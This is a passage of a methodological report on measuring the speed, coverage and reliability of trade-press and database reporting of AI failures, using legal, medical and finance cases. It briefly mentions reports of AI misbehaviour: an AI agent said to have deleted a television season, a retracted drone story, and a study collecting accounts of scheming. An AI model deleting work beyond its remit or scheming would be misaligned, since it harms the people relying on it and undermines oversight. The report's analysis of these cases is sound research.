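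These cases show that a trade title can be months ahead or weeks behind, but not how often either happens. Trade titles were ahead in four of the seven, but even if the cases had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 18% to 90%.

The seven cases are not a random sample. They are well known because newspapers covered them, courts punished someone or a reporter's work attracted attention. A trade exclusive that no newspaper ever followed is missing from the table because it has no second date, although its lead is the longest of all. The TruDi surgical device is also missing, because Reuters reported it and no earlier trade story has come to light. Leaving out unfollowed exclusives makes the trade press look slower than it is, while leaving out cases like TruDi makes it look faster, and seven famous cases can't show which effect is larger.

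### A fair test of speed

A better study would start from failures that neither competitor had selected. It could work like this:

1. Draw failures at random from primary records in each profession.
2. Before searching, fix the definition of a failure and the lists of trade titles, general outlets and databases.
3. Search every source for every failure, using the names of the parties, the case number or the product.
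4. Record the date on which each source first made the failure public, or the date of the last search if it had not done so.
5. Note what each article or entry cites, to find out who learned of the failure from whom.

Primary records matter because a sample of failures drawn from trade articles would automatically give the trade press perfect coverage, and a sample drawn from AIID entries would do the same for the AIID. For law, researchers could use the court orders listed in Charlotin's registry, after removing the few entries that came from the press. For medicine, they could use the FDA's device reports, although they would have to discard the many that do not show whether AI was involved. For finance, they could use regulators' enforcement notices.

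Public relations has no good equivalent. Newspapers' correction and removal notices are probably the closest, but Press Gazette's own investigations prompted some of them, so the sample would favour Press Gazette.

The lists of outlets have to be final before the search begins. Their size also matters, because a comparison of 200 trade titles with one database mostly measures the advantage of having more sources. Reporting results for individual titles would help too, since a regulator can realistically read five publications but not 200.

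A study with a modest budget could measure a source's coverage well but not its speed. About 100 failures per profession would be enough to estimate coverage to within ten percentage points, but comparing speed would take far more. If the AIID contained 5% of the court orders in the sample, 100 orders would produce only five cases with an AIID date, and 50 such cases would require about 1,000 orders.

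The test also misses failures that left no primary record, such as the law firm memos with invented citations. If trade publications are best at finding these failures, the test would understate their value.

#### Failures that a source has not reported yet

Some failures in the sample will still be missing from a source when the study ends, and leaving them out would make the source look faster than it is. Suppose a database lists three of five failures 10, 30 and 60 days after the court orders, and has not listed the other two when the study ends on day 200. The median delay of the three listed failures is 30 days. Including the other two as delays of more than 200 days raises the median to 60 days.

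Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the true value lies beyond the point where the researcher stopped looking. Counting these failures as permanently absent would be equally wrong, because an editor might add them on day 201. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people can make a similar mistake with raw incident counts by treating missing data as an absence of harm.

In a real study, the researcher will have followed some failures for years and others for weeks. The standard way to handle this difference is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. For each day that an entry appears, the method takes the failures that were still unlisted and under observation and calculates the share that the database did not list that day. Multiplying these shares together gives a curve of the proportion still unlisted after any number of days. A failure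 that the researcher has followed for only 30 days counts towards the first 30 days of the curve and then drops out.

The most useful results would be each source's median delay, the interquartile range of its delays, and the share of failures it had published after 30 days, 90 days and a year. If a database never lists half of the failures, its median delay cannot be calculated, but its 90-day share still can. If a trade publication reported a failure on day 20 and the database had not listed it by day 200, the publication's lead is at least 180 days.

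### The date of a database entry

The AIID's incident date is not the day the database reported the failure, as the invented court case showed. Its meaning also varies between entries.

Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for dating an incident. The first choice is the date of the harmful event, then the date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode, then the earliest event in a connected series. If none of these is available, editors can use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the first public report of harm, and as a last resort the publication date of the entry's founding article. If an incident is dated by its founding article, a researcher who relies on this field would find no delay between the incident and the article, whatever the real delay was.

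The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* describes a "Reporting Lag" chart of the time between each incident and its first published report. This measures how long the press took, at least among the articles that contributors submitted. It does not include the time between the article and the database entry, so it can't be used to compare a publication's speed with the database's.

Two better dates are available. The database stores the date a contributor submitted each report separately from the article's publication date, according to the list of data fields in Richards and colleagues. The earliest submission date for an incident is normally the earliest day the entry could have existed, but the public could see the entry only after an editor approved the submission.

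Old copies of the database can supply the other limit. If a failure is missing from one copy and present in the next, its entry became public between the dates of those copies. Richards and colleagues downloaded the AIID on 10 March 2025, and their data included the UnitedHealth case. Its entry therefore appeared no more than 728 days after STAT's first article on nH Predict, which gives the two-year limit in the table. Regular copies would narrow the range to days or weeks.

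### Estimating how many failures both sources missed

To calculate a source's coverage, researchers need the total number of failures, which nobody knows. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

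The same reasoning works for two lists and is known as capture-recapture. If one source contains n1 failures, another contains n2, and m failures appear in both, the estimated total is:

n1 × n2 / m

Suppose trade publications reported 60 failures in a year, a database listed 40, and 20 were in both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 failures. The two sources together contain 80 different failures, so about 40 are in neither. The trade press would have covered 50% of all failures and the database 33%.

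With numbers this small, researchers often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 118, with a margin of error from about 90 to 146.

Epidemiologists use the method to check how complete a medical database is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine such studies of France's hospital database. Estimates of its completeness included 37% for hantavirus fever and 73% for invasive meningococcal disease, so even an official national database can miss more than half the cases of a disease.

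The method depends on strict conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which combined hospital records with reports of drug side effects, gives a typical list:

- Both sources define a case in the same way.
- All cases have the same chance of capture.
- The population is closed, meaning that no cases join or leave it during the study.
- Both sources cover the same period and area.
- Researchers identify every case that appears in both sources.
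- The sources are independent, so being in one does not change a case's chance of being in the other.

AI failures could violate nearly all of these assumptions. Matching mistakes alone can cause large errors in the estimate. If a researcher missed five of the 20 shared failures because the trade articles did not name the companies, the estimate would rise from 120 to 60 × 40 / 15 = 160.

#### When one source copies from the other

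The AIID draws on trade reports, so the two sources are not independent. Suppose that 10 of the 20 shared failures are in the database only because contributors read about them in trade publications. Without those 10, the database would have had 30 failures, 10 of them shared, and the estimate would have been 60 × 30 / 10 = 180 instead of 120.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". They compare these cases to fish that a researcher sets aside from the first catch and adds to the second, which don't help estimate how many fish are in the lake. To measure the effect, they simulated a population of 200,000 people and three sources. The sources were independent except that two of them referred 20% and 30% of their people, respectively, to the third. The standard model for independent sources estimated 154,400 people, which is 23% too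 low.

Adding a third source, such as general newspapers, can correct for this only with a further assumption. With three sources, every known failure falls into one of seven groups, according to which sources contain it. But a model that allows for every possible connection between the sources has eight unknowns, so researchers have to assume one of them away. They usually assume that the link between any two sources is the same whether or not a case is in the third. Jones and colleagues show that referrals often violate this assumption.

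A real example concerned people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Records of drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 people. Four models estimated the total number of users at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual assumption leads to the highest figure, which would mean that 2.7% of adults under 65 used these drugs, a share that experts considered infeasible. All four models fitted the data perfectly, so no statistical test could choose between them, and the choice had to rest on knowledge of how people moved between the services.

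To measure whether a source reports AI failures earlier or more completely, researchers need to find out how each entry reached the AI Incident Database (AIID). It would help a good deal if the AIID's submission form asked contributors where they first heard of the failure. Citations alone would miss a newsletter that led a contributor to a court order if the contributor cited only the order.

#### When some failures are easier to find

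Two sources can also overlap too much without copying, because both are more likely to report dramatic events. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, 100 dramatic and 900 dull, and each source independently reports 60% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the dull ones. Each source then reports 60 dramatic and 90 dull failures, or 150 in all. They share 36 dramatic and 9 dull ones, or 45. The estimated total is 150 × 150 / 45 = 500, half the true number.

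Estimating dramatic and dull failures separately would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with failures that have no chance of publication. Suppose that the 120 failures in the first example are only the ones that could become public, and that another 380 ended in confidential settlements. The trade press would still contain 60 failures and the other source 40, with 20 in both, so the estimate would still be 120. The trade press would seem to cover half of all failures when it covered 12%.

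The estimate can also be too high if trade publications concentrate on near misses while a database accepts only actual harm, because the two will then share few cases. For the AIID and the trade press, copying and shared interest in dramatic events probably matter more, so an estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Even so, the only certain minimum is the number of different failures that researchers have found.

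A small overlap also makes the result unstable. The estimate in the example would be 800 if the two sources shared only three failures, and 1,200 if they shared two. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* attributes its wide margins of error to how few patients its three sources shared. The method would probably give no usable estimate for a narrow trade such as PR, where the AIID has hardly any of Press Gazette's cases.

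### Correcting for the greater visibility of large losses

Researchers who study operational risk in banks have a method that can work with a single source if each failure has a size. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events, so it includes rogue traders and faulty software. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, analysed two commercial databases of losses above $1 million. The vendors compiled them from news reports, court filings and company filings with the SEC.

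A bank can hide a small loss more easily than a large one, so public data overrepresent large losses. Suppose banks suffer 900 losses of $2 million and 100 losses of $50 million, and 10% of the small losses and 80% of the large ones become public. A database would then contain 90 small losses and 80 large ones, so the two would look almost equally common. Dividing each count by the share of those losses that became public recovers the true figures of 900 and 100.

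In practice nobody knows those chances, so de Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimate them from the data. They assume that each loss has its own hidden threshold and becomes public only if it is larger than that threshold. Let x be the size of a loss, f(x) the true distribution of sizes, and G(x) the probability that the threshold is below x. The distribution of the losses that become public is then:

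f(x) G(x) / ∫ f(x) G(x) dx

The top line multiplies how common losses of size x are by their chance of becoming public. The integral below it is the share of all losses that become public, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Size here means the natural logarithm of the loss as a multiple of $1 million, so a $10 million loss has an x of about 2.3. For the true distribution, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues use:

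f(x) = exp(−x/b) / b

This is an exponential distribution, which they chose because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, suggests it for the logarithms of very large losses. The one unknown, b, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If b were 1, a tenth of the losses above $1 million would exceed $10 million, compared with one in a hundred if b were 0.5.

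The correction depends heavily on the exponential assumption, which fixes the general shape of the true distribution and so lets the model attribute departures from that shape to selective publication. If real losses followed a different shape, the correction would be wrong, and the public data alone might not reveal it.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found significant reporting bias, and correcting for it significantly reduced the estimate of the capital a bank needs to cover operational losses. The corrected estimates were still large, consistent with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some big international banks were setting aside, and often exceeded the capital charge for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices.

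De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that the two databases agreed closely on American losses, with a median of $6 million in both. But the databases drew on similar news sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was complete. The same would be true if the AIID and AIM showed similar patterns. Business disruption and system failures, which could easily include a failed AI model, were also among the rarest types of loss in both databases. The researchers could not tell whether these losses were actually rare, seldom disclosed by banks, or often misclassified by the databases.

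#### What would carry over to AI failures

The dollar model would work only for failures with a known financial loss, which excludes most cases from law, medicine and PR. The size of the loss is also a poor guide to whether an AI failure becomes news. Mata v. Avianca led to a $5,000 fine but has 58 reports in the AIID, largely because it was new and easy to understand. There is also no evidence that the sizes of AI failures follow the distribution that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues assumed.

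The more general idea still applies. A researcher could estimate a failure's chance of being published from features such as its severity, year and country, and whether it involved a famous company. The researcher would then weight each published failure by one divided by that chance, so a failure with a 5% chance would count as 20 failures.

The random sample of primary records could be used to estimate the chance that trade titles report each kind of case, without assuming anything about the distribution of losses. If trade titles had reported 30 of 100 court orders with a fine and 5 of 100 with only a warning, the estimated chances would be 30% and 5%. Large American banks confidentially report detailed operational losses to the Federal Reserve for stress tests, so bank supervisors could similarly compare those reports with press coverage to see directly which losses become public.

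Weighting cannot account for failures that had no chance of publication, because the database contains none of them. Very small chances are nearly as much of a problem. A published failure that had a 0.1% chance of publication would count as 1,000 failures, so one doubtful article could dominate the result.

### Tagging the databases by type of outlet

A study based on existing data would take much less work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compiles 9,705 entries from three incident databases to study how organisations respond to AI failures: 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. Each entry has one news article. The data are public, and the paper's example of an AIID record includes the web domain of the article's publisher.

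A researcher could list the domains and label each as a trade publication, general news, technology news, a primary record or something else. Many outlets presumably recur, so this would take far less work than labelling 9,705 articles one by one. It would give the first good estimate of how much each database relies on trade reports. The three databases would need separate figures because AIM supplies 72% of the entries and would dominate a combined figure.

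The share of reports that come from trade publications would still not show who reported a failure first. Popchanovska and colleagues took the first article linked to each entry, which may not be the earliest. Because the AIID favours open sources, a trade exclusive may be further down the list or missing. AIM has a similar bias towards large outlets. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined AIM in 2024, when it took each headline from the outlet with the most web traffic. The trade share would therefore probably be too low. Popchanovska and colleagues also left in failures that appear in more than one database, so anyone measuring the overlap would have to match the entries first.

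Nobody appears to have published such a count. The closest is the AIID's "Media Landscape" chart, which sizes each web domain by its number of reports but does not group domains by type of outlet. Chen and colleagues grouped the AIID's reports by subject, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* did the same with AIM's. Ledford called for research on almost the same question, how the reports in incident databases vary with the news source and its audience.

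The AIID offers its complete database for download, including every report attached to an incident. Tagging all of these reports, instead of only the first, would show how many incidents have any trade coverage. Comparing publication dates would show how often the earliest attached report came from a trade publication.

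## How to verify a trade report

Measuring a source's speed or coverage is only useful if its reports are true. A trade report of an AI failure usually combines five claims, and the evidence for one can be much better than the evidence for another:

1. The event happened.
2. An AI system played a part in it.
3. The system was the product that the report names.
4. The AI caused the error.
5. Harm followed.

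According to the AI Incident Database, CSET's scheme for classifying the database's incidents has separate questions for harm, AI involvement and the link between them, and annotators can answer "maybe" if they can't tell AI from ordinary automation. Some incidents in the database fail CSET's test of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour.

### The withdrawn CorMedix opinion

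On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to Neals that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and contained quotations that did not appear in their supposed sources. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, 23 July. Bloomberg Law seems to have reported this first, and the ABA Journal followed with *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* on 24 July.

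Many readers must have suspected a chatbot, but Lichtman's letter did not mention AI and the judge's staff declined to comment. By 4 August, an unnamed source had told Reuters that a temporary assistant had used AI. In October, Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals what had happened. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake.

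| Claim | *ABA Journal*, 24 July | Reuters, by 4 August | Neals's letter, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Established | Established | Established |
| AI played a part | Open | One unnamed source | Admitted |
| Which product | Open | Open | ChatGPT |
| AI caused the errors | Open | The same unnamed source | Very likely, though Neals did not trace each error |
| Harm followed | Mostly open | Mostly open | Neals said there was no irreparable harm |

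The *ABA Journal* article was accurate and carefully worded, but it established only the first claim. It also reported that lawyers in another lawsuit had already cited the faulty opinion, which is some evidence of wider effects. CorMedix may have lost little, since Neals's corrected opinion in August also refused to dismiss the case.

Readers can easily guess the wrong product. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, also withdrew a faulty ruling that summer. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, according to a Reuters article in TribLive, but a reader might have assumed that both rulings involved ChatGPT.

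Court records often cannot confirm a trade report's claim about which AI tool caused an error. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that the tool was identified in only 34 of 114 American cases involving lawyers (30%). In Vaquill's larger count from October 2026, the share was 117 of 587 (20%). Even a lawyer's confession may not establish which tool was responsible. In a Fifth Circuit case from February 2026, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors.

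Causation is even harder to verify. Paeth and colleagues point out that it depends on whether the harm would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. In the CorMedix case, the errors probably would not have existed without ChatGPT, but nobody outside the judge's office would have seen them if staff had not filed the wrong draft. Both the use of ChatGPT and the filing mistake were causes, so "AI error" and "human error" are each fair but incomplete descriptions.

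Sometimes a report blames an AI for a failure it did not cause. One news story said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) uses this example to explain why its researchers had AI models check each incident record against a primary source. The checks led to corrections in 76 records and contradicted two others. Most of the problems were wrong details rather than false stories, though the researchers had favoured well-documented incidents.

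Journalists often can't get the evidence that would show what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, while developers and the companies that use their systems can collect much more. A trade reporter who has a hospital's memo but not the software's logs can often establish that something went wrong, but not what caused it.

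### Many articles with one origin

The AIID's entry for Mata v. Avianca contains 58 reports but far fewer independent accounts. The Verge, PCMag and Voicebot all credit the *New York Times* in their opening lines. The Volokh Conspiracy worked from the judge's order of 4 May, and most of the other reports retell the same court papers. Reporters who attended the June hearing heard Steven Schwartz's explanation themselves, so their articles add some independent evidence. But the strongest evidence that he used ChatGPT is his own sworn statement, which would be just as strong if only one newspaper had reported it.

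Databases typically hold several reports of each event. *RiskNet* (2026) matched 6,124 news reports to 1,752 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, or about 3.5 per incident.

The Manchester case, in which someone without a lawyer relied on made-up citations, shows how a single report can come to look like several. The original article in the *Law Society Gazette* named neither the case nor a source, and marked parts of the story with phrases such as "the Gazette understands". Others then repeated it:

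- Trethowans' *Litigant in Person uses ChatGPT in UK Court Case* (2023), an article by a law firm, credited the *Gazette* and kept some of its caution ("it is said that").
- AI Incident Database's *Incident 709*, which has the *Gazette* article as its only report, describes the events as fact. It also credits the judge with an investigation, although in the *Gazette*'s account it was a barrister who checked the citations.
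- Charlotin's registry includes the case on the strength of the same article.
- The Conversation's *Hallucinated cases are affecting lawyers' careers* states as plain fact that the litigant admitted relying on ChatGPT.

The five accounts amount to one article with unnamed sources. The *Gazette* may well be right, but the four later accounts don't make that any more likely.

Outlets can also add errors when they repeat a story. *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) retold Bloomberg's story about CorMedix but dated the withdrawal 31 July, eight days after it happened.

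Official documents can also contain errors. Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals relied on the docket and on articles from the *ABA Journal*, *Law360*, Reuters and Above the Law, and one of its footnotes wrongly names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case. Grassley also wrote that the corrected opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied that it did, and quoted the footnote on page 10. A reader can quickly settle this disagreement by checking the opinion itself.

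Even the original report can be wrong. In 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society published a report on its conference in which a US Air Force colonel described a simulation where an AI-controlled drone "killed" its operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reports that both specialist and mass media picked up the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that on 2 June the society added a notice that the colonel had misspoken and that the simulation was only a thought experiment. The account was false even though its source was a named, senior expert and a professional body had published it.

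#### Tracing a report to its origin

A researcher can trace most stories in six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim to be checked, such as "the tool was ChatGPT".
2. In each article, find the sentence that supports the claim and note whom or what it credits.
3. Follow those credits back until they reach a document or a person with direct knowledge.
4. If an article credits nobody, search earlier articles for the same unusual phrase, number or mistake. An article that dates the CorMedix withdrawal to 31 July probably didn't come from the docket.
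5. Open the original document, and look for later corrections to it.
6. Group the articles by origin and count the groups.

The second step matters most with AI-generated summaries. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) uses the term "source laundering" for summaries that place a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports. Readers may then assume that the publisher reported everything in the paragraph.

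### From anonymous tip to court finding

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | A screenshot of a chatbot's answer | It is easy to fake |
| Article with unnamed sources | The *Gazette* on the Manchester case | Outsiders cannot question the source |
| Named witness | The colonel's account of the drone | The witness may be mistaken |
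| Original document | Lichtman's letter to the judge | It may support only some of the claims |
| Admission by those responsible | Neals's letter about the intern | They may leave out what embarrasses them |
| Finding by a court or regulator | A lawyer's suspension | It comes late and may not settle AI's role |

The ranking applies to each claim separately. Lichtman's letter was excellent evidence of the errors and no evidence at all about ChatGPT.

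A court ruling is the strongest confirmation of a trade report. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court unanimously suspended a lawyer in November for dishonesty about four hallucinated cases, among other violations. But a court does not always need to decide whether anyone used AI. University of Salford's *Generative AI and the courts* describes an English case in which a barrister cited nonexistent decisions and denied using AI. The High Court concluded that the barrister had either made them up or used AI without checking and then lied about it. Either was serious enough to refer the barrister to the regulator, so the court did not decide which had happened.

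Statements from those responsible also need careful checking. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* places evidence from a party to the incident in its top level, alongside regulators' reports. This ranking makes sense for technical details that only the company knows, but less sense for questions of blame. Wingate, for example, first attributed the faults in his ruling to "clerical errors", according to The Washington Times (2025), and acknowledged the use of AI only after Grassley asked.

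The main collections of AI failures require different levels of evidence. Charlotin's registry requires the most, normally a court's finding or implication. Even so, it lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted. Charlotin told Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, that this means the court suspects AI and nobody has confessed. AI involvement is therefore the court's inference in more than half of these entries, although a wholly invented case is a strong reason to infer it.

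The AIID accepts alleged harm, so a single article with unnamed sources can be enough, and the OECD does not verify the articles it uses. Both can therefore list a failure long before a court rules on it, but they will also include more false or misattributed cases. A researcher who combines the three collections should record the rule under which each case was included.

It also helps to record how certain each detail is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that people who report incidents mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that later reports update the first. A CorMedix entry written in July 2025 would have marked the errors as known and the AI tool as unknown.

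### How much a second report should count

Readers can use odds to calculate how much a new report should change their confidence in a claim. Suppose a banking newsletter reports that a lender's AI tool has rejected creditworthy applicants. Before reading the report, a regulator thinks the odds that this is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

The regulator multiplies these odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the newsletter would publish such a report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would do so if the claim were false. If the chances are 30% and 5%, the ratio is 6:

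1/4 × 6 = 6/4

The odds are now 6 to 4, or 60%.

The next day, a news site rewrites the newsletter's story. The ratio for the site's report depends on how likely the site was to run the story, if true and if false, given that the newsletter already had. If the site rewrites everything in the newsletter, it would have run the story either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%. If the regulator instead treated the rewrite as a second independent report with a ratio of 6, the odds would rise to 36 to 4, or 90%.

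A copied story may add a little evidence. Perhaps the site calls the lender first and drops a few of the false stories, so that it runs 50% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.1, which raises the probability to 62.5%. To reach 90%, the regulator would need stronger evidence, such as a report by someone who had independently found rejected applicants and seen their files.

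Evidence can also lower the odds that a report is true. Suppose the newsletter mentions a lawsuit, and the regulator searches the court's records but cannot find it. If the search would fail 20% of the time when the story is true and 90% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2/9, and the probability that the story is true falls from 60% to 25%.

All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure for a trade publication. The ratio also differs between claims, because a newsletter may be very reliable about who was refused a loan but much less reliable about whether AI was the reason.

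### False accusations and late warnings

The amount of proof needed depends on how someone plans to use the report. Suppose that falsely naming a lender in public would do nine times as much damage as staying silent about a real fault. Naming the lender is then justified only if the claim is at least 90% likely to be true. The regulator who counted the rewritten story as independent would have put the probability at exactly 90%, when it was actually 60%.

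If the story is false, asking the lender about it privately does much less damage than recording it as fact in a database. If missing a real fault were nine times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, a 10% probability that the story is true would justify asking. The original newsletter report is therefore more than enough reason for a regulator to investigate, but not enough to record the failure as fact.

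Waiting for proof of every claim can also leave people without a warning they need. Neals confirmed that AI was involved about three months after the first press reports, but lawyers who had cited the opinion needed to know about its errors at once. The *ABA Journal* could warn them without accusing anyone of using AI. Publishing the established claims and marking the rest as unconfirmed avoids much of the conflict between speed and fairness.

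#### Defamation

A false accusation can also lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how the activist Robby Starbuck hopes to prove actual malice in his case against Google over statements by its AI tools. Private individuals usually have less to prove, and English law is generally more favourable to claimants.

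Someone who repeats a libel can also be liable for it, even if they add "allegedly". Fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings usually have more protection, which is another reason to cite the docket instead of an article about the case.

AI-written summaries can also introduce false claims. In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI-generated search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. An incident database that uses a language model to describe named companies could contain the same kind of error, though the ruling did not concern such databases.

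#### Replies and corrections

People and companies should see the specific claims about them and have a chance to answer before publication. A refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, since Neals's staff might have refused regardless of what caused the errors. A denial belongs in the record even if it seems doubtful.

Corrections need to reach copies of an article as well as the original. The defence news site TWZ added the colonel's retraction to its drone story, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, but kept the headline. Anyone who had saved the first version would have missed the update. AIM's summaries have a similar weakness because its software does not normally revise them. Database editors could reduce the problem by rechecking the original article after a few months and dating any changes.

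Pfefferkorn's study of court filings is a good model. It lists the guesses behind the data, such as whether a lawyer worked alone, and gives an email address for corrections. Pfefferkorn also read the court orders instead of relying on Charlotin's labels, and removed three of the original 117 cases because two did not involve lawyers and one was a duplicate.

#### Confidential sources

Many of the best trade stories depend on sources who would lose their jobs if a reporter named them. These sources can be right well before anyone confirms what they said. In the CorMedix case, the unnamed source was right about both the assistant and the accidental release at least 11 weeks before Neals's letter.

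An editor or regulator can ask the reporter how the source knows, whether the reporter has seen documents, and whether another outlet spoke to the same person, all without asking for the source's name. The last question matters because two articles based on one source count as one report in the odds calculation. Anyone who follows up with the company should leave out details that only a few employees could know.

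Reports that nobody can verify may still be useful in large numbers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected accounts of AI misbehaviour from public posts, compares them to the reports of suspected side effects that patients submit to Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines. Even if no one can verify every one, similar reports from patients who don't know each other can justify investigating a drug, though not accusing a particular doctor.

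## How regulators and AI developers could search trade publications

Medicines regulators collect voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors, and also search medical journals for reactions that doctors have described in print. Health agencies search the news for disease outbreaks in much the same way. No regulator or AI developer appears to have published an account of searching trade publications systematically for AI failures, so these medical and news searches are the best guide to how such a search could work and how many false alarms it would raise.

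### Side effects in medical journals

A doctor who sees an unusual reaction to a drug may write about it in a journal without reporting it to anyone. Companies that sell medicines in the EU therefore have to search the medical literature for reactions to their products. But dozens of companies may sell the same generic drug, and each would find the same article and report the same patient. To avoid this, EU law requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to search the literature itself for selected substances.

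A contractor does the work. EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015) sets out the steps:

1. Every weekday, the contractor searches a large database of journal articles for each substance, using its official name and its synonyms. It searches two more specialised databases once a month.
2. Within a day, a reviewer reads the titles and abstracts and records a reason for rejecting each unsuitable article.
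3. The reviewer checks the remaining articles for duplicates and obtains the full text, with a translation if necessary.
4. The contractor writes a report on each patient, within 7 days for a serious reaction and 21 days for a less serious one.
5. National regulators receive the report within another day, and the companies that sell the drug can download it.
6. If important details of a serious case are missing, the contractor normally writes to the article's author once.

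EMA publishes the search terms, the reasons for rejecting articles and the daily results, so a company that knows of an article the search missed can work out why. A search for AI failures would benefit from being equally open, since vendors and trade editors would quickly notice if a product name was missing from the search terms.

The service produced more than 58,000 cases in ten years, or about 16 a day, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The report does not include the number of those cases that led to a new warning about a drug. Most signals of any kind lead to no new warning. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential safety signals from all sources in 2025, and only 33 of the confirmed signals that the EU's drug safety committee assessed that year had come from EMA.

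EMA's *Medical literature monitoring* lists 309 groups of chemical substances and 100 groups of herbal ones, and says the agency's annual budget determines how many it can cover. Companies must still search for all other substances. A source can be worth adding for speed even if it contains nothing new. In April 2024, EMA added MEDLINE because articles appear there sooner, although they were already in the database it searched every day.

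Drug monitoring is weakest in its coverage of local journals, the sources most like the trade press. *Impact of literature reports on drug safety signals* found surprisingly few cases from local journals that the big databases do not index, although these journals outnumber the indexed ones several times over. The paper suggests that companies may not search them properly, partly because almost no EU country recommends a list of titles. The databases also lacked 84 of the 157 cases reported at scientific meetings. An agency that searched only one large news archive could easily miss small trade titles and conference talks in the same way.

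Drugs are also easier to search for than AI products, because every medicine has a standard international name, and a doctor writing a case report will use it. AI products change their names, and an article may mention only "the hospital's new software".

### Outbreaks in the news

Local news often mentions an outbreak before the government announces it. ProMED, an email service that began in the 1990s, relies on human moderators to select such reports. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), run by Canada's public health agency, uses software to filter news in several languages. People still have to analyse the results, as *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France* notes. Harvard University's HealthMap searches every hour in fifteen languages, according to *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*. The World Health Organization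 (WHO) hosts a newer system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which draws on more than 13,000 sources. *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities* describes how national agencies help review and extend the list.

#### How early the warnings came

In its early years, GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 WHO-verified outbreaks from July 1998 to August 2001, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. On 27 November 2002, it detected reports of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, China. The illness was SARS, which WHO declared an outbreak more than three months later, in March 2003.

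The usual lead time is much shorter. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* matched 322 outbreak reports from ProMED and WHO. ProMED reported outbreaks four days before WHO on average, but individual reports ranged from 54 days earlier to 37 days later. The trade press's lead times in the AI cases vary just as widely.

Combining systems greatly improves coverage. In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) tested seven of them on 29 avian flu events that governments officially reported in or around March 2010. Individually, the systems detected between 38% and 72% of the events before the official notice. Together they detected 93%, on average 10 days early. Six events appeared in only one system.

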